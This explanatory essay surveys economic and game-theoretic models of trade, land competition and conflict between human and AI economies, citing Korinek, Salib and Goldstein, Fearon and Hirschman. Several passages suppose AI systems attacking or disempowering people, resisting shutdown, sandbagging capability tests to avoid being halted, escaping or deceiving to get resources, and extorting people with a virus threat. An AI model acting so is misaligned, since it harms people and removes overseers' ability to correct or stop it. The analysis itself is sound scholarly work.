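All of this assumes that an AI would want to trade with people. A common objection is that "we don't trade with ants". *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't communicate with ants, not because they have nothing to offer. Ants could clean inside pipes or chase other insects off crops, and many householders would happily give them sugar to stay out of the kitchen. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they don't face the same obstacle.

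A shared language may not be enough for trade, however. An ant that understood words might still be unable to follow complicated instructions or keep a promise for a week, and people might have similar trouble working for an AI far more capable than they are. The AI would have to explain each job, check the results and guard against sabotage. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and the textbook example of comparative advantage leaves them out. If an hour of a person's work saved the AI 0.1 GPU-hour, but explaining and checking the work took 0.03 GPU-hour, the net saving would be 0.07 GPU-hour. At $100 per GPU-hour, her maximum hourly wage would fall from $10 to $7. If the overhead reached 0.1 GPU-hour, the AI would have no reason to hire her at any wage.

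A stronger party may also take what it wants. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that trading beats robbing the other side or forcing it to work. People take honey from bees, for example, without trading for it. Grace replies that stealing makes sense mainly if one thinks of trade as swapping things that already exist. Trade also creates new value, which a thief forgoes. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade relies on a similar idea. But this argument helps people only if they have something to sell that the AI can't more cheaply produce for itself or take by force.

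### When neither side buys

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way trade can fail, even without attacks or communication problems. In the model, buyers care about where their money goes after they spend it.

An agent in the model can be a person, an AI, or a whole group such as the population of a country. The total amount of money never changes. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money with each seller and a fixed fraction on its own products. A dollar spent with a given seller always brings the same benefit. Agents care only about their average benefit in the long run, after money has circulated many times.

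Take two agents, A and B. A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and the rest at home, while B spends a fraction q of its money on A's products. In the long run, A holds a share q/(p + q) of all the money. If a dollar brings A a benefit of a at home and b when spent on B's products, A's long-run benefit is:

V(A) = q × [p × b + (1 − p) × a] / (p + q)

When A buys from B, it may get more for each dollar, but it has fewer dollars to spend because some go to B. If B spends everything on A's products and A buys nothing in return, A ends up with all the money. If A also spends everything on B's products, it ends up with half. To make up for this, A would have to get at least twice as much for each dollar from B as it gets at home. The same goes for B. If either side gets less than double, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own spending)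 is no trade.

If each side starts with half the money and gets a benefit of 1 from a dollar spent at home, the long-run results are as follows.

| Spending | A dollar spent on the partner's products brings 1.5 | A dollar spent on the partner's products brings 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend only at home | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Both spend everything on the other's products | 0.75 each | 1.5 each |
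| Only one side buys from the other | 0 for the buyer, 1 for the seller | 0 for the buyer, 1 for the seller |

In the middle column, full trade would leave both sides better off than no trade. But each side could raise its benefit from 0.75 to 1 if it stopped buying, so trade breaks down. In the right-hand column, a side that stopped buying would lower that benefit from 1.5 to 1, so full trade can last. No trade is also an equilibrium there, because neither side gains by being the only one to buy. In a third equilibrium, each side spends half its money at home.

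With more agents, it can be a mistake to buy from the seller that offers the most benefit per dollar. In one example from Cai and colleagues, an agent gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one seller and 1 from another. It still does best to spend everything with the second, because that seller spends half its money with the agent and the first spends only 1%.

The paper takes its title from a result about two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. The AIs offer every buyer more for a dollar than the humans do, so they buy only from themselves or each other, and no money flows from them to the humans. Any human who kept buying from the AIs would eventually run out of money, so the humans also buy only from themselves or each other. The AIs therefore contribute nothing to the humans, however good their products are. The same would happen in the earlier example if the town bought its medicines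 from the AI producer across the river and the producer bought nothing from the town.

This does not refute Smith, because the model leaves out what Smith's argument depends on. Its AI sellers never run short of chips, so they never have a reason to hand work over to people. Its prices also don't adjust, whereas in a real market people whom nobody wanted to hire would accept lower pay until an AI that was short of chips found them worth hiring, if only for $1 an hour. Cai and colleagues leave different kinds of products and growth in the money supply to future work. The long view they assume also fits a government deciding on imports better than a household, since few people choose a seller based on where that seller shops.

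The humans in this equilibrium are no worse off than if the AIs did not exist. They can still trade with each other, which is also the outside option for Restrepo's workers in their zone without AI. But the model contains no land or electricity, so the AIs cannot make it more expensive for the humans to get by on their own.

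## What if the two economies need the same land and energy?

Two economies that never trade with each other can still compete for land and energy. If the AI side has more and more to spend, people's rents and energy bills will rise, even if no AI ever deals with them or threatens them.

### One model for people and machines

Economists usually call what people use up consumption and what machines use up investment. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike, because both absorb goods to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and both supply labour. Korinek notes that a machine does not have to be conscious to absorb resources. It may not have to pay for them either, since a computer virus takes what it uses.

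The core of the model is two equations:

Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

X^h + X^m = Y

Y is everything the economy produces. L^h is the amount of human labour and L^m the amount of machine labour, while A^h and A^m measure how productive each is. T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land, and F is the function that gives output from these inputs. X^h is the part of output that people absorb and X^m the part that machines absorb. The two parts add up to Y, so a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Each population grows or shrinks depending on how much its members get.

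Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses American national accounts for 2018 to estimate the shares of output that people and machines absorb. Consumption, a proxy for what people absorb, was 68% of GDP, and investment, a proxy for what machines absorb, was 18%. The measure is loose, because investment includes new houses. Korinek thinks it greatly understates what AI absorbs, because companies book most of that as an ordinary business expense.

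Another set of slides, Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), uses a specific version of F in which machines can do any human job:

Y = T^α × (A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^(1−α)

In a competitive market, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent. Suppose α is 0.5 and 100 people produce 1,000 units of output. They earn 500 in wages, or 5 each, and the landowners collect 500. If 300 machines join them, each as productive as a person, four times as much labour works the same land, but output only doubles, to 2,000. Each person's wage falls to 2.5, and total rent rises to 1,000.

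Anyone who lives on wages alone has lost half their income. But if people own all the land, they now receive 250 in wages and 1,000 in rent, which is 250 more than their total income before the machines arrived. The machines earn 750. If that only just covers their upkeep, people receive everything else the economy produces. Korinek observes that this outcome can mean either that people own the machines or that the machines are free but have no wealth. At the opposite extreme, machines own the land and collect the rent.

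If machines keep getting more productive, the same land can support more of them. Korinek concludes that the value of an extra human worker and the size of the human population then both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. This doesn't happen if machines never get more than their upkeep, if they have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or if they need something that only human labour can produce. Restrepo argues that AI would eventually do some of every essential type of work, which makes the third exception less likely. The second is also less likely because people and machines both need energy, which leaves ownership as the main protection.

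The population could fall without famine, since couples who cannot afford a larger home may have fewer children. The pressure could also take decades to appear, because machines might at first bid mostly for things like silicon, which people do not need for food or housing.

### Machines that go their own way

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz also consider what would happen if superintelligent machines separated themselves entirely from humanity. According to the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, they expect that the machines would control a growing share of scarce resources and leave most people without enough to live on. In a second scenario, rich people who have enhanced themselves with technology do the same to everyone else.

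Korinek argues that a machine economy without people would not run out of customers, because machines can produce goods for other machines, such as chips, power stations and repairs. People's spending would therefore give them no leverage over such an economy. The two economies would still compete for land even if they were separate, because they would be on the same planet.

### Fifty years of bidding for land

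Suppose people spend 90 a year in total and machines spend 10. Human spending grows by 2% a year and machine spending by 10%. Each side always spends a fifth of its budget on renting land, the amount of land never changes, and the rent goes to landlords who belong to neither side. The two sides don't trade with each other, and nobody makes threats.

Each side gets land in proportion to what it spends, so people start with 90% of it. After 30 years, human spending has grown to 163 and machine spending to 174, and the human share of the land has fallen to 48%. After 50 years, people spend 242 and machines 1,174, and the human share is 17%. Rents have by then risen about fourteenfold, while people spend only 2.7 times as much on land, so a village that once rented ten fields can afford two.

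These people can buy 2.7 times as much as before of anything whose price has stayed the same. But they have lost land because somebody else got richer faster, much as second-home buyers can price local families out of a seaside village.

How much land people keep depends mostly on how much faster machine spending grows than human spending. If machine spending grew by 5% a year, people would still have 68% of the land after 50 years. Growth of 10% a year for 50 years would multiply machine spending by 117, which may be impossible on a fixed amount of land. Machines could also build upwards or move to deserts that few people want.

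### If people own the land

Now let people own all the land and collect the rent, with everything else as before. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a formula that fits this case:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of other income + δ × share of land owned

Here δ is the fraction of its budget that each side spends on land, 0.2 in the example. The 90 and the 10 are now the two sides' incomes before any rent.

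| Year | Human share of land if outsiders own it | If people own all of it | If machines own all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| 30 | 48% | 59% | 39% |
| 50 | 17% | 34% | 14% |

Even when people own all the land, they use less and less of it, but they collect the rent. In year 50 the rent comes to 354, including rent on the plots they use themselves, so their income is 596 instead of 242. They could use more of the land themselves, but they prefer to rent it out and spend the money on other things. Their income also stops falling further behind, because rents eventually grow almost as fast as the machine economy. The share of the land they use never drops below 20%, however rich the machines become.

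Machine growth leaves people with less land to use if others own the land, but makes them wealthy landlords if they own it themselves, even though the machines may behave the same way in both cases.

Rents rise in this example because both sides have more to spend every year, which cheap AI does not guarantee. Song shows that automation raises the rent on a fixed resource only if buyers spend less in total on the automated good, leaving them more to spend on the resource. If the price of computing power halved and buyers used three times as much, they would spend 50% more on it and have less left for land.

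Owning a power station protects people less than owning land does, because machines can build more power stations. If machines covered a desert with solar panels, a family's gas plant could become worthless, while the owner of the desert would do better.

### How people could lose their share

Even if people as a group own the land, many individuals own none. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, but most of a house's value usually comes from the building or from having other people nearby. Trammell points out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A home is therefore a small claim on land, although Trammell thinks land might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories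 start to fill the world.

People could also sell their land. Korinek lists greater patience as one reason machines might accumulate resources. Suppose a field brings in $100 a year forever. An owner who wants a 10% return would value it at $1,000, while a machine that would accept 2% would pay up to $5,000. Both would gain from a sale at $3,000. If the seller invested the money well, her children might be no worse off, but if she spent it, they would have neither the field nor its income.

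Korinek suggests a "human reservation", meaning land that people hold under restricted property rights. A ban on selling this land to machines would let people keep collecting rent. Banning leases too would keep all the land for human use, but in year 50 of the example, people would have 242 to spend on things other than land, instead of 477.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owners can keep their position, even if nobody takes their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics. Within a century or two, they had become minor figures, in many countries without violence. Factories produced far more per acre than farms, so industrialists could pay the market rent and keep most of what they made. Most of the growth went to new firms, in which the landowners held no shares.

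In terms of the land example, the share of spending on land fell. If that share were 2% instead of 20%, people who owned all the land would use only 19% of it in year 50, barely more than if they owned none, and their rent would be about 29 instead of 354. Owning a fixed resource protects people only while it stays scarce relative to everything else that production needs.

Shares in companies have a different weakness, because new companies keep appearing. Beren argues that if even 1% of the value created in each round of growth goes to newcomers, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. At that rate it would halve in about 69 rounds. Beren thinks the real figure is much larger than 1%, probably more than half. Nobody can create new land in this way, so the argument applies to land only as land becomes less important. Even so, Beren expects most people to live better than they do now.

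Owners may also have little control over what they own, especially if AI managers act too fast for them to supervise. Korinek sees an early form of this in large technology companies, which put resources into their own growth while shareholders have very limited control. A shareholder in such a firm might hold very valuable shares but receive no dividends for decades.

### When electricity earns its owners nothing

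*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the electricity and all the firms but can still end up with nothing to consume.

Each firm in the model runs one machine. The software fixes how many copies the machine makes of itself before it turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. The copies inherit the software, with occasional errors. The firm decides how much electricity to give its machine and can unplug it, but nobody can rewrite the software. The total supply of electricity is fixed.

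Ideally, every machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and everything else it produces goes to people. A machine that makes 1.05 copies produces less for people but leaves more descendants. If buyers can see exactly how each machine works, prices can keep such machines rare, because nobody pays for the surplus copies and so firms don't waste electricity making them. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all of them fetch the same price and get the same amount of electricity, and the ones that copy themselves most come to outnumber the rest. Eventually so many machines share the electricity that each has just enough to replace itself. They make no consumer goods, and the price of electricity is zero because no firm can earn anything by using it.

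Ely and Szentes prove that good monitoring is not enough to prevent this. If buyers' information about how many copies a machine made is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is still that people consume nothing.

This is because very small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose a gauge measures how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers scrap all the copies from any machine with a reading above 1.1, since a machine that made exactly one copy could never produce such a reading. They would catch a machine that made 1.05 copies one time in eight, which is often enough to make its line die out. But they would catch one that made 1.01 copies only one time in 200, so its line would grow by about 0.5% per generation.

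This proof depends on large errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with 1.01 copies one time in 20, and its line would shrink. The model also leaves out governments, which could ban a design, and it gives no dates. At 0.5% per generation, a line that began as one machine in a thousand would need about 1,400 generations to become half of all machines. That would take thousands of years for robots that wear out every few years, but less than four years for software that copied itself daily.

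Still, the model shows that the case for ownership depends on the economy making things the owners want to buy. Korinek's landlords can live on their rent because their economy does. Owning all the electricity would not help people if every machine that ran on it made only more machines.

Whether selection would favour such machines depends partly on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people with foresight can choose AI systems for docility and obedience, as they did with domestic animals, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. It agrees that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two other institutions argue in a 2026 paper that the comparison with breeding is less reassuring, because breeders selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect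 on people's control over the animals' reproduction. But developers will probably select AI systems for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be harder to control.

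## Does trade make conflict between people and AI less likely?

Two economies that need the same land and energy have a reason to fight, but if they also trade, they could lose the gains from that trade by fighting. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to keep the peace for this reason, and they want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

### Why both sides attack

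The model is a game between two players, people and AIs. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side. For people, this includes switching an AI off or retraining it until it drops its goals. Ignoring the other side means getting on with one's own business.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for AIs |
| People ignore AIs | 0 for people, 5,000 for AIs | 3,000 each |

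If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs don't attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. The order is based on the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have used, that striking is better than defending, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation may be milder, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

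Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off might help a little. In one version of the game with such a law, people make the AIs work for them, and people get 3,500 while the AIs get 1,500. The AIs obey, since rebelling would bring them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer making the AIs work to leaving them alone. Together that is more than the 3,999 available, so both sides would again attack. The AIs also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise not to switch them off, since keeping it would cost people money every day.

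### Adding trade

If courts enforce contracts, each side in the model gains 3 from every round of trade. Either side can still attack for a prize of 5,000, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, a side has gained 5,001 from trade, which is more than it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a side expecting to trade for that long should keep the peace.

The rights to own property and to sue are meant to make contracts worth having. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights that people have, because an AI with a right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its workings private could quickly upset the balance of power, or hide that it had done so. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote.

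Even with all this, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same.

The more future trade is worth, the less trust each side needs to keep trading. If it is worth 5,001 to each side, attacking becomes the better choice for a side that sees even a one in a thousand chance that the other is about to attack. If it is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, a side should keep trading as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. At 10,000, it should accept a risk of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could exploit weak AIs, so choosing to trade with them instead would mean giving something up, which would show that people were sincere.

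*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar choice between trust and a pre-emptive strike. Its model also has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, but the peaceful one disappears once the AI has enough to gain from a confrontation. An AI that expects people to attack soon has more to gain from confronting them first.

### How patient the players must be

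The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on valuing a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the players are very patient.

Suppose a gain in the next round is worth d times as much as the same gain now, where d is less than 1. Trade that goes on forever is then worth:

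3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. If a round is a day, a player must value a gain one year away at 80% or more of its value today, which many people and firms do. If a round is a month, the figure is 99.3%, and hardly anyone values future gains that highly. The result depends on how much trade brings in each year relative to the prize. At one round a day, trade brings in 1,095 a year, or 22% of the prize, so a player who would be content with a yearly return below 22% should trade.

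The discount factor also has to include the risk that trade will end for other reasons. With daily rounds, a one in five chance each year that robots make human work worthless would be enough to make even a perfectly patient AI favor attacking. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months, and cared about what it could achieve before then, would also place little value on ten years of future trade.

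### A prize that grows

Another assumption in the model is that a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it has traded beforehand. This matters in the example in the article's appendix, where an attack is worth 10, each round of trade is worth 4, and the game lasts three rounds. After two peaceful rounds each side has 8. A third would bring it to 12, which is more than 10, so both keep trading. But an attacker is unlikely to give up the 8 it has already earned. If it kept them, attacking in the third round would leave it with 18, which is more than the 12 it would get by trading.

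When players keep their earnings and both know which round is last, each has a reason to attack in that round. Expecting this, each also has a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem in the main game by assuming that nobody knows when trade will end. Even so, a side deciding whether to attack should compare the prize with the trade still to come, because the 1,667 rounds already completed give it no reason to hold back.

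The prize should also grow, because trade makes the other side richer. Suppose each side saves the 3 it gets from trade each round, and an attacker could seize half of the other's savings. With d at 0.9997, endless trade is worth 10,000, twice the initial prize, so at first both sides are safe. But after about 3,300 rounds, or nine years if a round is a day, the prize has also reached 10,000.

Growing richer through trade need not make an attack more likely. Richer partners may trade more, which makes peace more valuable, and they can afford better defences. They can also arrange to destroy what an attacker wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would do great harm to AIs and less to people.

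### When one side is getting stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason rational parties fight anyway, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Powell (2006) argues that this commitment problem underlies preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future power, such as territory.

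*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this to AI. Suppose people and AIs share an output of 100 a year for ten years. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that output and give the winner the remaining 80 a year. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

If people attack now, they can expect 56 a year, or 560 in all. If they wait, the AIs could later expect 64 a year from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves people at most 36 a year. Even if people took everything in the first year, they would end up with only 424, so they do better to attack.

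Yet both sides could do better with a lasting split of 60 for people and 40 for the AIs. This would give people 600 and the AIs 400, whereas the AIs can expect only 240 from a war this year. But people know that from next year the AIs would have no reason to accept 40.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this trap and argue that trade avoids it because both sides gain. But the payoffs in their trading game are fixed, so neither side gets stronger. The ten-year example shows what trade would have to do. Suppose the two sides always evenly split the gains from not fighting.

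| What trade adds to output | What people get over ten years if they keep the peace | What they expect from attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 560 |
| 40 a year | 500 | 560 |
| 60 a year | 600 | 560 |
| 60 a year, but only for the first three years | 390 | 560 |

Trade can keep the peace here, but only if it adds more than 52 a year, over half of what the two sides produce without it. People must also expect it to last. In the bottom two rows of the table, they gain the same amount from trade this year, and they attack only because they expect it to stop.

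The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders of states care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade later. In his view, a state that depends heavily on trade is peaceful while it expects the trade to continue, but dangerous when it expects to be cut off. A standard example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo.

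If Copeland is right, the economists' dispute about whether human work will keep its value also matters for the risk of war. A credible forecast that robots will soon take over the last jobs could be destabilising even in a year of record trade, because each side would start to plan for a time when trade has ended.

Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, but not through a sudden one. AI capabilities sometimes increase suddenly. Some bargains would also shift power themselves. AIs would be weaker in every later negotiation if they agreed to an off-switch, as would people if they agreed to let AIs improve themselves. Goldstein does think trade could help in one way, because a rising power that is doing well from trade may have less reason to demand new terms.

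An attack by people could be a decision to stop developing more capable AI rather than a war. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this kind of choice. In the model, people halt development if they expect the next round of bargaining to leave them worse off than the present one, even when a different split of the gains would have made both sides better off. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to give people a share of the gains. Mohseni thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if people secure it while they can still halt development, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater strength.

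People also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that proved highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to do badly in tests, even one that means no harm but wants to keep operating. Goldstein expects poor information to cause trouble even if neither side deliberately hides anything. Two sides that disagree about who would win a war may find no bargain that both prefer to fighting, and there has been no war between people and AIs to help them judge the odds.

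### When rights would make things worse

Salib and Goldstein name three conditions under which AI rights would increase the danger. The AI must be moderately powerful when it gets the rights, able to threaten people but risking a lot if it fights them. It must be able to use its rights to become more powerful, for instance by buying computing power for research on itself. And it must become so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. Rights would then have delayed war from a time when people might have won to a time when they could not.

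They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks almost for certain, so rights can hardly make war more likely. But rights can make a war worse if they only delay it until people are less likely to win. Suppose people would win an early war half the time and a late war never. Rights would then have to prevent more than half of these wars to leave people safer than they would be without them.

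The three conditions are realistic, because developers are trying to build AI at about the human level and then improve it, and money buys the chips needed to improve it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the rights to come with duties. An AI could lose its contracts or property if it improved itself without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence. They would base the penalties on how far an offence helped the AI towards ungovernable power, since the offence might do no immediate harm. They also point out that an off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky.

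### What human conflicts suggest

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with studies of trade and conflict among people. A 1999 review by Barbieri and Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, but the question is far from settled.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 and found fewer military disputes between those that traded more, were democratic or belonged to the same international organisations. But Katherine Barbieri found that from 1870 to 1938, states with extensive economic ties were more likely to have military disputes with each other, though not more likely to go to war.

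Oneal and Russett disagree with Barbieri partly because they measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett compared trade between two states with the size of their economies, while Barbieri compared it with each state's total trade. A country that trades little, but almost entirely with one neighbour, depends heavily on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure but hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's.

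Oneal and Russett also judged each pair of states by how much the less dependent state relied on their trade, because they thought that state had less reason to avoid conflict. If their result carried over to AI, peace would depend on how much the AI economy needed people, regardless of how much people needed it. Trade might then protect people well at first, but less and less as machines took over the jobs people still did.

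But this evidence may not apply to AI. The states in these studies could not copy their populations quickly, as AIs might, and their relative power mostly shifted over decades. Most of the losers also survived their wars, whereas an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game is final, so the winner gains more. The larger prize and faster shifts in power both make conflict look like a greater danger between people and AI than between the average pair of trading states.

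Saumitra Jha's study of Indian towns is more encouraging. Towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the Middle Ages had less religious violence much later, even after that trade had ended. This suggests that trade can build habits and institutions that outlast it. But Muslim merchants had links to overseas markets that their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. People may have few such advantages over AIs, which can learn most human skills from data. The habits also took generations to form. Developers replace AI models every few months, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last.

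An experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Before the Israeli election of 2015, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. So even a small financial stake can make people less willing to risk a conflict, and people who did business with AIs might likewise become less keen to shut them down. But the experiment studied only people, so it gives no reason to expect that trading would make an AI more peaceful, except where peace served its goals.

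### Losing first place without a war

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects people to lose their dominance of the economy peacefully. Barnett forecasts that most wealth and political influence will pass to AIs and to people who have upgraded their own minds. Other people would eventually find that their work had no economic value, but they would have time to prepare and could retire comfortably. Like pensioners today, they would keep trading by spending income from property and government support instead of wages.

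Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* explains why the AIs might put up with this. An AI of roughly human ability might want only to make paperclips. If the law forbids it to own anything, it can get paperclips only by deceiving people or escaping. With property rights, it can earn money and buy them, whereas theft or violence might get it switched off. Barnett cites Fearon for the view that rational parties fight when bargaining fails, and that different values alone do not cause war between them.

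A commenter on the essay replied that owning property would not remove the temptation to break other laws. Suppose an AI could double its wealth if the people mismanaging part of a contract died, and it had a 40% chance of being caught if it released a virus to kill them. It might well take the risk. By Fearon's logic, both sides would do better if people paid the AI not to release the virus. But that deal is extortion, and the AI could soon demand more. An AI could also profit from starting a pandemic in secret even if it couldn't threaten one openly.

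Barnett answers that laws can be written so that most AIs do better by obeying them, whatever their goals. People also have conflicting goals, and they mostly live together in peace. The commenter doubts that this comparison helps, because nearly all people strongly want to fit in with those around them, and a powerful AI may not.

Retirement also weakens the reason for peace that Salib and Goldstein rely on. They point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though these companies can't vote, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Retired people offer AI firms less benefit. Suppose AI firms pay people 100 a year in rent for land, and people spend it all on goods that cost the firms 60 to make. The firms get their 100 back but have spent 60 making the goods, so they would be 60 better off if they seized the land, even though they would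 lose these customers.

Mohseni makes the same point more generally. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If it could do 95% as well without them, it would give up no more than 5% of its resources. People who needed 10% to live as well as they did before AI would then be worse off, even if both sides kept every contract. New technology could lower the share that people need, but once the AI can do without them entirely, their cooperation gives it no reason to leave them anything.

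Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. But the AI could leave people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni also accepts that satisfying people who want only a comfortable life would take few resources, so an AI with limited aims would have little reason to harm them. People who also want the power to correct the AI will get that power only if the AI cares about them enough to accept correction.

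## When does trade give one side power over the other?

Even without going to war, an AI economy and a human one could threaten to stop trading with each other. The threat gives one side power if the other would suffer badly from a break in trade. Ordinary buying and selling can create that dependence without anyone planning it, as in the town that closed its drug plant. Economists and political scientists have studied such threats since the 1940s, but they wrote about states and companies run by people, so applying their theories to AI-run systems is an inference.

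### Germany and Bulgaria

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade can make a state more powerful. The supply effect is that a state can import what it needs to be strong, such as oil for its army. The influence effect is that a state can threaten to stop trading with a country that depends on the trade.

The influence effect comes from the gains from trade. The more a country gains by trading with a partner, the more it would lose if the partner stopped. Hirschman added that influence depends on how long and painful the adjustment would be. A farmer who has planted tobacco for one foreign buyer, for example, can't switch to wheat in the month the buyer leaves.

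Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade in either direction. Germany could easily have replaced Bulgaria, while Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for more than half of its exports. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price. The high prices drew small countries into the trade and could make them dependent on Germany, because their goods became too expensive for other buyers.

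Later research casts doubt on how much of this dependence Germany caused. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. But a country that has lost its other trading partners is just as exposed, whatever caused the loss.

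Lopsided dependence is also common today, according to Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) in *Economic Power in International Trade*. They used data on who buys what from whom across 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate a break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries. In the model, buyers and sellers shift some of the lost trade to existing partners, but prices stay fixed, so the results describe the initial shock. Measured as a share of each country's economic activity, one country's loss was more than four times the other's in the median pair, and at least ten times the other's in nearly 30% of pairs. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less in each case.

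Most of this gap comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Trade deficits make almost no difference. If the same holds for trade between AI-governed and human-governed economies, an AI economy that grows faster than the human one would gain leverage every year, even if the trade between them never changed.

### Watching and cutting off

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, but much trade passes through hubs, intermediaries that nearly everyone uses. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what flows through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect).

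A hub can become a weapon even if nobody designed it as one. Banks join the payment network that other banks already use, and each new member makes that network more attractive to the next bank. Leaving is hard because a rival network is of little use until many other banks join it too.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. In the 1990s, SWIFT refused to share its data with governments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data to trace money going to terrorists.

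The United States and the European Union later used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran, where 19 banks and 25 other institutions relied on it in 2010. In 2012, under pressure from Washington, the EU banned financial messaging services to the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's negotiators made lifting the ban a priority in the talks on its nuclear programme, and its removal became a key part of the 2015 deal. Iran also faced other sanctions, so the case doesn't show how much the SWIFT ban achieved by itself.

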